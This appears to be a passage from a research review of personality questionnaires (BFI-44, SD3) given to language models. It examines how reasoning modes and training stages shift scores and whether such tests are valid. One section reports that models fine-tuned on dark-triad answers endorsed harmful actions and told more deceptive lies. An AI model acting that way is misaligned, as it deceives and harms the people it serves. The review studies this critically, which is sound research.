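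Each run presented the 71 statements of the BFI-44 and SD3 one at a time, in random order, with the earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. Most models completed 250 runs, and the Claude models completed 70. The researchers discarded any run with an unusable rating. They instructed the models to answer with one digit and added "Don't overthink it", which may have shortened the reasoning.

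The reasoning experiment used a temperature of 0.6 in both modes, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. This is close to the Qwen team's recommendations for Qwen3, which are 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, according to *NeuReasoner* (2026).

For each statement, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation (SD) of its ratings across runs and its perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−log *p*), which equals 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the rating it gave. A rating with a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a nearly certain rating has a perplexity close to 1.

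| Models | What differs | Design | SD of ratings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Low, medium or high effort | Mode comparison | Rises with effort (p < 0.001) | Falls (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 to 32 billion parameters | Thinking off or on | Mode comparison | Higher with thinking (p < 0.01) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and 235B-A22B | Thinking off or on | Mode comparison | Higher with thinking (p < 0.01) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
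| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Thinking off or on | Mode comparison | Higher with thinking (p < 0.01) | Token probabilities unavailable |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Two separate models | Release comparison | Higher in R1 (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |

The p-values for gpt-oss come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of values in three or more groups. Follow-up tests also found a difference in both SD and perplexity between every pair of effort levels. The other p-values come from Mann–Whitney tests, which compare two groups.

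The paper's figure labels DeepSeek V3 and R1 as reasoning "off" and "on", but they are separate releases, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

The gpt-oss result is the most informative. Qwen3's two modes were trained on different examples, and that difference alone could change the ratings. This is less of a problem for the gpt-oss models because they reason at all three effort levels, and their ratings still vary more as effort increases.

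The p-values probably reflect consistency across questions more than across models. A single pair of DeepSeek models could not give p < 0.01 if each model counted once, so the tests must have treated the 71 statements as the sample. The August 2025 version seems to have treated the models as the sample. It reported a non-significant change in SD on the original questionnaires (p = 0.109) and an increase on versions reworded for language models (p = 0.016), where "Is talkative" became "I generate lengthy, detailed responses". A signed-rank test on seven pairs can give these values (14/128 and 2/128), and the study includes seven Qwen3 models. The second is the smallest p-value possible with seven pairs, so SD would have increased in all seven models.

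That version also found a U-shaped pattern on the original questionnaires (p = 0.030), in which thinking increased the spread in the smallest and largest models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that thinking usually made ratings more varied in the families tested, but not that it does so in every model.

The appendix to the August version plots mean scores with and without reasoning for each trait and model size, but Tosato and colleagues don't tabulate these means or test the difference. PERSIST therefore doesn't establish whether thinking makes a model more agreeable or less Machiavellian. They have published their code, so another group could rerun the experiment and report the means.

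### How ratings can spread while perplexity falls

Tosato and colleagues call it paradoxical that thinking makes ratings more varied and perplexity lower. The two results fit together once the variance is split into two parts. If *X* is the rating and *T* is the reasoning text before it, then

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *T*)] + Var(E[*X* | *T*])

The first term is the average variance within a reasoning text, or how much the rating would vary if the model sampled it repeatedly after the same text. The second is the variance between texts, which is large when different texts lead to different ratings. Perplexity depends only on how certain the model is of the rating after a given text, so it doesn't measure variance between texts.

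In this invented example with one statement, the model answers 3 or 4 with equal probability without thinking. With thinking, half of its texts lead firmly to 2 and the other half to 5. The last row shows a case where all the texts lead to 4.

| Condition | Mean | Variance within a text | Variance between texts | Total SD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking: 3 or 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
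| Thinking: texts settle on 2 or 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | About 1 |
| Thinking: texts all settle on 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 1 |

Perplexity is the same in the last two rows, although one model is erratic and the other always gives the same answer. A fairer comparison would measure uncertainty before the reasoning begins, by averaging the probability of each digit over many reasoning texts and then calculating perplexity. In the second row, 2 and 5 would each have a probability of one half, so perplexity would be 2, the same as without thinking, but the two possible answers are further apart.

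Research on reasoning texts supports both halves of this explanation. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured entropy, or how uncertain the next token is, throughout such texts. About half the tokens were almost fully determined by what came before, but a minority had high entropy, and the reasoning often branched at these tokens. A text with many such tokens has many chances to end at a different rating. Similarly, when Tosato and colleagues read their models' reasoning, they found different justifications for the same statement in different runs.

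As the model reasons, it tends to become more certain of its answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) found this in the reasoning model QwQ-32B when the reasoning led to a correct answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning also sharpens the probabilities when a model scores the quality of a text, a task closer to rating a questionnaire statement.

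However, the amount of sharpening depends on the model. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether uncertainty at the answer token could identify the mistakes of models that answer questions about images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.72 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking but only 0.49 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, because Qwen's answer was already determined before that token. Since models differ this much, it is not surprising that perplexity fell clearly in some PERSIST families but not significantly between V3 and R1.

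### Do the models lack a consistent personality?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

Sampling noise is one of them. At a temperature of 0.6, a model that answers directly makes one random choice per rating, while a thinking model may make hundreds before it reaches the digit, so an equal temperature does not mean equal randomness. Each run also used a new order of statements, so the experiment can't separate the effects of order and sampling. Repeating each order twenty times would separate them, because any variation between runs with the same order must come from sampling.

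The reported variation can also be small. Tosato and colleagues emphasise SDs above 0.3 in the largest models without thinking, and warn that responses two or three SDs from the mean could appear as sudden changes in behaviour. But if a model answers 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth, its mean is 4.9 and its SD is 0.3, so the 4 is three SDs below the mean even though it hardly amounts to a change of personality. An average SD of 0.3 could also come from a few very unstable statements among many stable ones, which would be more worrying, so the distribution of SDs matters more here than the average.

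Ceiling and floor effects complicate comparisons of SD. On a scale from 1 to 5, a statement with mean rating *m* can have an SD of at most √((*m* − 1)(5 − *m*)), which is 2 when the mean is 3 and 0.87 when it is 4.8. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may look steadier because their scores are closer to the ends of the scale. The same issue affects the reasoning result. Suppose a model without thinking always rates "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" as 1, for an SD of zero. With thinking, the model concludes in one text out of ten that revenge doesn't apply to software and answers with a neutral 3. The SD rises to 0.6 and the mean to 1.2, though the model is no more vengeful. Published means for each statement would show how often this happens.

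In a separate test with paraphrased statements, keeping earlier answers in the conversation made ratings much more varied in models below 50 billion parameters and less varied in the four larger ones (p < 0.001 for both groups). Six of the seven Qwen3 models in the reasoning experiment are below that size, so conversation history could also have amplified the effect of thinking in these models, if one unusual early rating influenced later ones. Running the reasoning experiment with a separate conversation for each statement would test this.

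Conversation history also affects how much the variation in ratings carries over to the trait scores. If nine ratings each have an SD of 0.6 and vary independently, their mean has an SD of only 0.2. If the ratings within a run tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.5, the SD of the mean is 0.45. Unstable ratings can therefore produce a fairly stable trait score or an unstable one, depending on this correlation, which Tosato and colleagues don't report.

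Studies that assign a personality have found steadier scores. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) asked six models to play patients and complete a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of them, the SD averaged only 2–4% of the mean, and 30% of the combinations of statement and condition gave exactly the same score every time. For GPT-OSS, the SD averaged 7.7%, which would fit the PERSIST result, but one model is weak evidence. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-reported scores of assigned characters barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. Neither study refutes PERSIST, because a detailed role may steady the answers, but both show that today's models can answer consistently under some conditions. *PTCBENCH* also found little variation without an assigned role, though it used only five trials.

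PERSIST has no human baseline for this kind of consistency. The human SDs in its charts describe differences between people, not how much one person's answers would vary across 250 shuffled copies of the same test. The experiment also doesn't show that architecture causes the variation, because the models it compared also differ in size and training. It does show that one run of a questionnaire is a poor measurement and that thinking often makes it worse.

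If thinking raises the SD from 0.5 to 1.5, as in the invented example, a researcher comparing releases needs nine times as many runs to estimate the mean equally well. This variation also weakens the evidence for the neuroticism gap that Han and colleagues measured between V3 and R1. The neuroticism score appears to rest on only 36 ratings. If variation in the reasoning text gave R1's ratings an SD of 1, the standard error would be about 0.17, as large as the gap.

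### Moral judgements in five models

The closest controlled comparison on a related measure concerns moral judgements. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The scenarios included trolley problems, violations of loyalty or purity, and current dilemmas such as predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times in an "instant" mode and three times with light thinking, using the same weights in both. Each time, it gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework it had applied, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules).

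Agreement between the five models was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 with thinking, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). This measure compares the models with each other, so it could stay the same even if thinking changed all their verdicts in the same way. How often a model's majority verdict flipped between modes is more relevant to whether thinking changed its verdicts.

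| Model | Mean reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts changed | Named frameworks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

These changes are small, and some are probably noise. Within one mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework it named varied on 4 to 22. Comparing two batches of instant answers would show how many majority verdicts flip when the mode stays the same. Without that baseline, a flip rate of 1% is no evidence of an effect, and 9% is only suggestive.

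Madur also found that thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23 on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, although the confidence interval for the increase includes zero. On the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed, agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.95. Regression to the mean could explain both changes. The scenarios were sorted by their instant-mode results, which include some chance disagreement and agreement, so a second measurement would tend to move both groups towards the average even without thinking.

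Unlike PERSIST, this study found no general increase in inconsistency. When Madur changed details such as a person's nationality or religion, three models gave more consistent verdicts with thinking on, and the other two were equally consistent either way. There were only ten sets of variants, so DeepSeek's improvement from 0.30 to 0.10 is a difference of two sets. On reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten consistent pairs out of ten to nine. A yes-or-no verdict has less room to vary than a five-point rating, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

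The amount of thinking differed by a factor of 80 between models, so it is hard to say what "thinking on" means across companies. Claude used 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two. Gemini's instant mode still allowed minimal thinking, so its comparison was between less thinking and more. A personality study that reports only "with reasoning" could leave out equally large differences in the amount of thinking.

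### Other tests in both modes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the clearest published averages from a value inventory in both modes. Thinking increased the weight it gave to Benevolence, as described above. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) also tested models in both modes, but it gave them a person's Big Five scores and asked them to predict that person's answers to other questionnaires. This measures what a model infers about people, so the results can't show whether thinking changes the model's own scores.

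*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) likewise asked models to imitate individual survey respondents. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, but it brought the variance of the answers closer to that of real people. For Google's Gemma 4, the ratio of model variance to human variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93. More variation is an improvement in that task because real respondents differ from each other. But in PERSIST, one model answers the same statement repeatedly, so more variation makes its score less reliable.

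When models judge the credibility of sources, thinking also seems to adjust existing tendencies without creating new ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. In both modes, all four were influenced by methodological language and failed to penalise impossible statistics. Thinking changed how strongly methodological language influenced them, and the change differed between models.

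### What a mode comparison cannot isolate

Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, compared with 11,394 when it was on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted tokens that signal reflection on another mathematics test and found 113 with thinking off, while the older chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced none. A reasoning-trained model with thinking off is therefore not equivalent to a chat predecessor.

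This leakage is probably less serious for questionnaires, where the prompt asks for a single digit and leaves little room for visible reasoning. Researchers can check for it by counting how often no text comes before the answer, one of the measures *Thinking Inertia* (2026) uses to test whether turning thinking off works.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off measures only the effect of writing out the reasoning, even if the switch works perfectly, because both modes use weights that reasoning training has already changed. Suppose a chat model scores 4.0 on agreeableness when it answers directly and 3.9 when prompted to reason step by step. After reasoning training, it scores 3.7 with thinking off and 3.6 with it on. The difference between the two modes is 0.1, which does not include the 0.3 drop that training caused in both scores.

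Testing the chat model both ways as well would show whether training changes the effect of reasoning on the score. With S(C, on) for the chat model prompted to reason and S(C, off) for its direct answers, the change is

[S(R, on) − S(R, off)] − [S(C, on) − S(C, off)]

In the example this is zero, because writing out the reasoning lowers the score by 0.1 in both models. PERSIST included chat models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but its reasoning experiment did not prompt them to reason, so it can't be used to calculate the second bracket.

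Five of the seven Qwen3 models are a further complication because they learned to reason mainly by distillation from larger models. Their results show how thinking affects models trained to imitate a reasoning model, not models that went through reasoning reinforcement learning.

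## Training experiments that move personality scores

No published study appears to have given a Big Five or dark triad questionnaire to successive training checkpoints of one reasoning model. In the closest study, one group gave open models a questionnaire about inner life after each training stage. Only one reasoning model had a complete sequence of results, and its scores fell during reinforcement learning, but not by much more than sampling noise could produce. Other kinds of training move scores easily, so it would not be surprising if reasoning training did too, but those experiments don't show in which direction.

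### Checkpoints of the Olmo models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

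*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) tested these checkpoints with a 48-item questionnaire designed for language models. Scale A covers distress, flaws and risky ambitions, with statements such as "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B covers warmth, absorption and meaning, with statements such as "Even little things can make me happy". Scale A overlaps in content with neuroticism and the dark triad, and Scale B with extraversion and agreeableness, but neither can replace a measure of those traits.

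Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, from 0 to 1. OLMo 2 32B gave too few valid answers after SFT.

| Model | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think (reasoning) | 0.46, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.62, 0.75, 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.51, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.68, 0.70, 0.65 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.52, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 0.48, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.65 |
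| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | –, 0.44, 0.41 | –, 0.75, 0.74 |

In the last stage, the Think model's scores fell by 0.08 on A and 0.11 on B, while the four Instruct models' scores fell by an average of 0.01 and 0.02. However, each model answered each statement only once, at a temperature of 1. If a single rating has a sampling SD of 0.2, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.06, so both of the Think model's drops are between one and two standard errors.

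The drops in score also seem to reflect a change in response bias. Each scale has 24 statements, four of which are reverse-keyed, so a model whose agreement with every statement drops by 0.14 will score about 0.09 lower on both scales. A similar change probably explains DeepSeek-R1's lower scores on all five traits.

A later model, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, scored only 0.25 on A and 0.45 on B. If it is the same model after more reinforcement learning, the decline continued and is too large to be noise, but Plisiecki and colleagues don't give its training history. Their wider data are inconclusive. In an earlier sample of 50 models, reasoning training correlated with lower A (−0.40). Among the 183 open-weight models they scored later, an indicator for reasoning training, which covered 15 models, had no detectable effect (−0.014, confidence interval −0.227 to 0.110). Several reasoning models are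 missing, including Olmo 3 7B Think after its last training stage and all three Ministral reasoning models, because they gave too few valid answers.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the large changes in A happen during SFT and that the later stages only refine them. That doesn't fit the 32B Think model well, because its A score fell by 0.09 from the base model to SFT, about as much as it fell in the RLVR stage. The answer format also changed between the base model and SFT. The base models could output only the numbers on the scale, whereas the trained models answered through their chat templates.

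The Olmo 3 checkpoints hardly differ on another kind of test. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to their decisions about gambles and found no systematic effect of DPO or the reinforcement learning stage. For the 32B Think model, the fitted values for explicitly described gambles were identical at all three stages. Two of those values were exactly 1,000, which looks like a limit of the fitting procedure, so the fit may have missed small changes.

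### Reinforcement learning on stated opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups of Americans give different majority answers, such as 200 questions that divide the political parties. They made 11 versions of the training data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained every model with SFT first, then trained some with DPO, GRPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1) or both.

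All the methods exaggerated the majority in the data. When one group's answers made up a modest majority of the training data, the model gave those answers more often than they appeared in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a set of sampled answers, so it has little to learn from once the samples agree. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers matched the proportions in the data much more closely.

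The team also tried to undo preferences that training had instilled in Llama-3.1-8B. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed any preference. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it started, and when training included GRPO, no mixture could restore balance from some starting points. Reinforcement learning can thus fail to change an established preference even when the reward targets it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning targets mathematics and code, so it might affect self-description even less. However, it usually runs for much longer, and these experiments concerned opinions rather than personality traits.

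### More pretraining, including on mathematics

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B, a base model, on 11 mixtures of text, with about 68.6 million tokens from each source. This training used no rewards or example answers. They trained the "Scientific Mathematician" variant on scientific preprints and mathematics. They then gave every variant the Machine Personality Inventory, a Big Five test of about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

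The study's control was the original model. The other ten variants are a better control because they also had extra training. The last column gives the calculated mean for those ten variants.

| Trait | Original model | Mathematician | Mean of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.95 | 3.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.15 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
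| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.98 | 2.92 |

The mathematician variant's largest shift was a fall of 0.34 in extraversion, but extraversion fell in all 11 variants, so this shift has little to do with mathematics. Compared with the other ten, the mathematician variant is 0.16 lower on conscientiousness and 0.14 higher on agreeableness. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher agreeableness to the cooperative "we" of mathematical writing. But the variant trained on preprints, philosophy and biomedical abstracts had a similar balance of personal pronouns and scored only 2.98 on agreeableness.

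A more basic problem is that the answers may be close to random. Choosing blindly among five options gives a mean of 3 and an SD of 1.41, and the original model's means lie between 3.07 and 3.33, with SDs between 1.32 and 1.44. Base models follow instructions poorly, so small shifts could reflect a changed preference for certain option letters. The mathematician model also got worse at science and mathematics questions, falling from 53% to 50% on a standard benchmark, so its training is a poor substitute for reasoning training.

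### Fine-tuning on dark triad questionnaires

Supervised fine-tuning can move scores much further with far less data. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven chat models: four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The training data were older questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, each answered to get the highest possible score. The Machiavellianism set had 36 statements, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64 (44 for the GPT models, because 20 broke OpenAI's usage policies). The team reworded some statements so that half the training answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree".

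They then gave each model the SD3 five times. The SD3 shares no statements with the training sets. The last row is calculated from the SD3's key.

| Fine-tuned on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
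| All three sets | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |
| Any respondent who rates every statement 4 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.56 |

Machiavellianism scores were the highest with every training set. Lulla and colleagues compare this to human data, in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy are correlated. But the psychopathic models' scores are also within about 0.1 of what a respondent would get by mildly agreeing with every statement. The balanced training answers should have prevented such indiscriminate agreement, and separate results for the reverse-keyed statements would show whether they did.

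The best control in this experiment is a set of "light" models, trained on the same statements with the opposite answers. Their average SD3 score fell to 1.89, so whether fine-tuning on questionnaires raises or lowers dark scores depends on the answers. The experiment had no control group trained on an equally small set of unrelated material.

The models' behaviour also shifted. Models trained on all three sets endorsed harmful actions in 44% of dilemmas where neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify the harm, compared with 22% for the original models. They told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies out of a possible three, up from 1.03. The models answered by choosing whether to take the action, so a greater readiness to say yes could contribute here too.

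This experiment shows that training a model on a small amount of supervised data about itself can move its scores by more than a point. R1's supervised data included "self-cognition" examples among hundreds of thousands of others. The experiment gives no evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Newer models and the Narcissus Hypothesis

A reasoning model may also differ from an older chat model simply because it is newer. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, propose that models become more eager to please over time, because their training data contain more and more text that earlier models wrote to satisfy users. They collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between October 2019 and November 2024, rescaled each trait to run from 0 to 1, and combined them:

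social desirability = (openness + conscientiousness + agreeableness − neuroticism − extraversion + 2) / 5

The combined score rose by 0.047 per year (p < 0.001). Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, conscientiousness scores rose by 0.31 per year and agreeableness scores by 0.23, while neuroticism scores fell by 0.22. Extraversion, which the formula oddly counts as undesirable, showed no trend.

If this drift is real, a reasoning model released a year after its chat counterpart should score higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness even if reasoning training does nothing. Drift can't explain much of the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which came out about a month apart. It would also raise conscientiousness, but the reasoning model scored lower on that trait in all three matched pairs from Han and colleagues.

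The trend is doubtful, however, because the type of model changed along with the date. Most of the earliest models are base models, and most of the later ones are chat models. GPT-NeoX, a base model from February 2022, scored 3.02 on agreeableness, while T0++, an instruction-trained model, scored 4.12 on the same questionnaire. Among later chat models tested with the BFI, the score hardly rises. GPT-3.5 (2022) scored 4.03, while Llama 3.2 and GLM4 (both late 2024) scored 3.90 and 4.00. The data also mix four tests and include no reasoning-trained models.

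A jump in scores from base to chat models would fit other evidence better than a steady drift would. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after alignment training. Ye and colleagues report the same profile in more advanced models, which differ from less advanced ones in both age and training.

### What could cause a shift after reasoning training

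Rewarding correct answers could change personality scores indirectly. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) shows that this kind of training, at its optimum, multiplies the probability of every correct reasoning text by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to incorrect ones, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward ignores style, but styles that lead to more correct answers become more common. Suppose a model writes half its solutions in a cautious style that is right 80% of the time and half in a breezy style that is right 40% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the cautious style's share rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. That style could then carry over to questionnaire answers, though nobody has shown that it does.

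This is one of four candidate causes, and they predict different things.

| Candidate cause | When the shift should appear | With thinking off | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | During reinforcement learning, growing with the number of steps | Remains | Olmo 3 32B Think fell on both scales in its last stage |
| Supervised reasoning texts | After SFT, and in distilled models | Remains | Distilled R1 models showed no regular shift in values |
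| Another round of preference training | After DPO or preference rewards | Remains | Scale B rose after DPO in both Olmo 3 Think models, but not consistently in the Instruct models |
| Deliberation before answering | Whenever the model reasons, even without new training | Disappears | Claude 3.7 Sonnet put more weight on Benevolence with thinking on |

The second cause could work even if the reasoning texts never mention personality. Liu and colleagues found that student models picked up their teacher's opinions when distilled on data that contained no explicit opinion questions. A distilled model could therefore inherit its teacher's personality scores, so a shift in its scores would not be evidence that rewarding correct answers caused the change.

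Comparing the Olmo Think checkpoints can't fully separate the first cause from the fourth. They all write reasoning before they answer, but reinforcement learning may change that reasoning as well as the weights. Testing each checkpoint with and without reasoning would help.

A more direct test is already possible, because the institute has released intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning on code without the usual fine-tuning first. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed this model over 2,400 steps and found that its accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so abilities outside the rewarded task do change. Researchers could give the BFI-44 and SD3 to the same checkpoints and allow only the digits 1 to 5 as output. In a pilot by Plisiecki and colleagues, that restriction raised a base model's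 usable answers from about 5% with a chat template to 100%. It would also prevent any reasoning before the rating, so a change in scores would have to come from the weights. A control copy, trained for as many steps with rewards unrelated to correctness, would show whether rewarding correct answers mattered.

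## Whether the questionnaires measure traits in language models

A difference in score between a chat model and a reasoning-trained model is a difference in personality only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. For the Big Five, most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute 81–90% of the systematic variation between 56 models to response bias, compared with 9–16% among people. Their result doesn't prove that models have no stable dispositions, and they didn't analyse pairs of chat and reasoning-trained models. But it means that a small change in score is weak evidence of a change in personality until someone has checked whether response bias changed too.

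### What a valid score requires

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random noise. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of statements *k* and the average correlation *r* between them after recoding:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine statements with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.79, and psychologists usually accept anything above 0.7. A high alpha means that respondents who score high on one statement tend to score high on the others. A shared trait would cause this, but so would a general tendency to agree, if most of the statements are forward-keyed.

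Alpha also requires respondents who differ from each other. A model under greedy decoding always gives the same answers, so researchers either treat each model as one respondent or create variation within a model by assigning it different personas. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the average alpha of the BFI-44 under assigned personas was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits, about the same as in people. When the researchers varied parameter settings instead, GPT-4o mini's alpha was close to zero on every trait because its answers hardly changed. An alpha from personas therefore describes how coherently a model plays different characters, which it could do well without having a personality of its own. Alpha also differs from repeatability, which PERSIST found to be worse when models reason before answering.

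Factor structure is the pattern of correlations among the statements. Psychologists usually model the rating of statement *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, the loading λ_i is how strongly the rating depends on it, the intercept α_i is the expected rating when ξ is zero, and ε_i is everything else. In people, extraversion statements load mainly on one factor and hardly at all on the other four. Jones and Paulhus, in *Introducing the Short Dark Triad (SD3)*, made a similar check for the dark triad. Their four studies had 1,063 participants in total, and the structural analyses in the first two yielded three factors. Nobody can assume that the same structure holds for language models.

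Measurement invariance requires the equation to be the same in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define it as

P(answers | trait level, group) = P(answers | trait level)

Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Weaker versions require only equal loadings, or equal loadings and intercepts, across groups. Comparing average scores requires at least equal loadings and intercepts, because a difference in intercepts changes the scores even when the trait level is the same.

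For example, suppose a chat model and a reasoning-trained model are equally extraverted, but the reasoning-trained model treats "Is talkative" as a statement about the length of its output and rates it one point higher than the chat model does. Its score on the eight-statement BFI-44 extraversion scale will then be 0.13 higher. This is as large as the average gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in the data from Han and colleagues, although they used a different scale.

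Comparing a reasoning model with its chat predecessor therefore requires measurement invariance between the two models, so that the difference between their scores is meaningful, and between models and people, so that the difference can be called "extraversion". If invariance holds only between the two models, they differ in something, but it may not be the human trait.

Invariance can fail even within one model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which translating a statement changed models' scores by 5–20%. This is a reason not to compare scores from Russian and English questionnaires.

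### Early results for and against

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues made the best-known early case for the questionnaires in a 2023 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to Google's PaLM models, using personas to create variation. They reported that the scores were reliable and valid, and that the personality they induced in a model also showed in the text it generated. This gave later researchers a reason to use human questionnaires on models, although PaLM is now several generations old and none of its models was reasoning-trained.

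Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used the same personas in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested the chat models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

Sühr and colleagues first compared the models, without personas, with 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. They defined agree bias as the average recoded rating of the forward-keyed statements minus that of the reverse-keyed ones. Someone who answers consistently should score near zero, as people did on average. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5 and tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

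For the second experiment, the researchers gave each model 100 personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga, and asked it to complete the BFI-2 as each one. They then tested whether the answers fitted the five-factor structure. The table shows the results for two ways of presenting the statements, together or in separate conversations. CFI and RMSEA measure fit, and a good fit has a high CFI and a low RMSEA. The human fit values come from the 50-item questionnaire.

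| Respondents | Alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.10–0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.20–0.39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Usual threshold | At least 0.70 | At least 0.95 | At most 0.06 |

Alpha was acceptable for all three models, but the fit was very poor. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability here, because it assumes a structure that the data don't have. Their conclusion also weakens the case from PaLM that the questionnaires measure traits, insofar as it rests on high reliability. However, they point out that PaLM or the longer IPIP-NEO might have produced a better fit.

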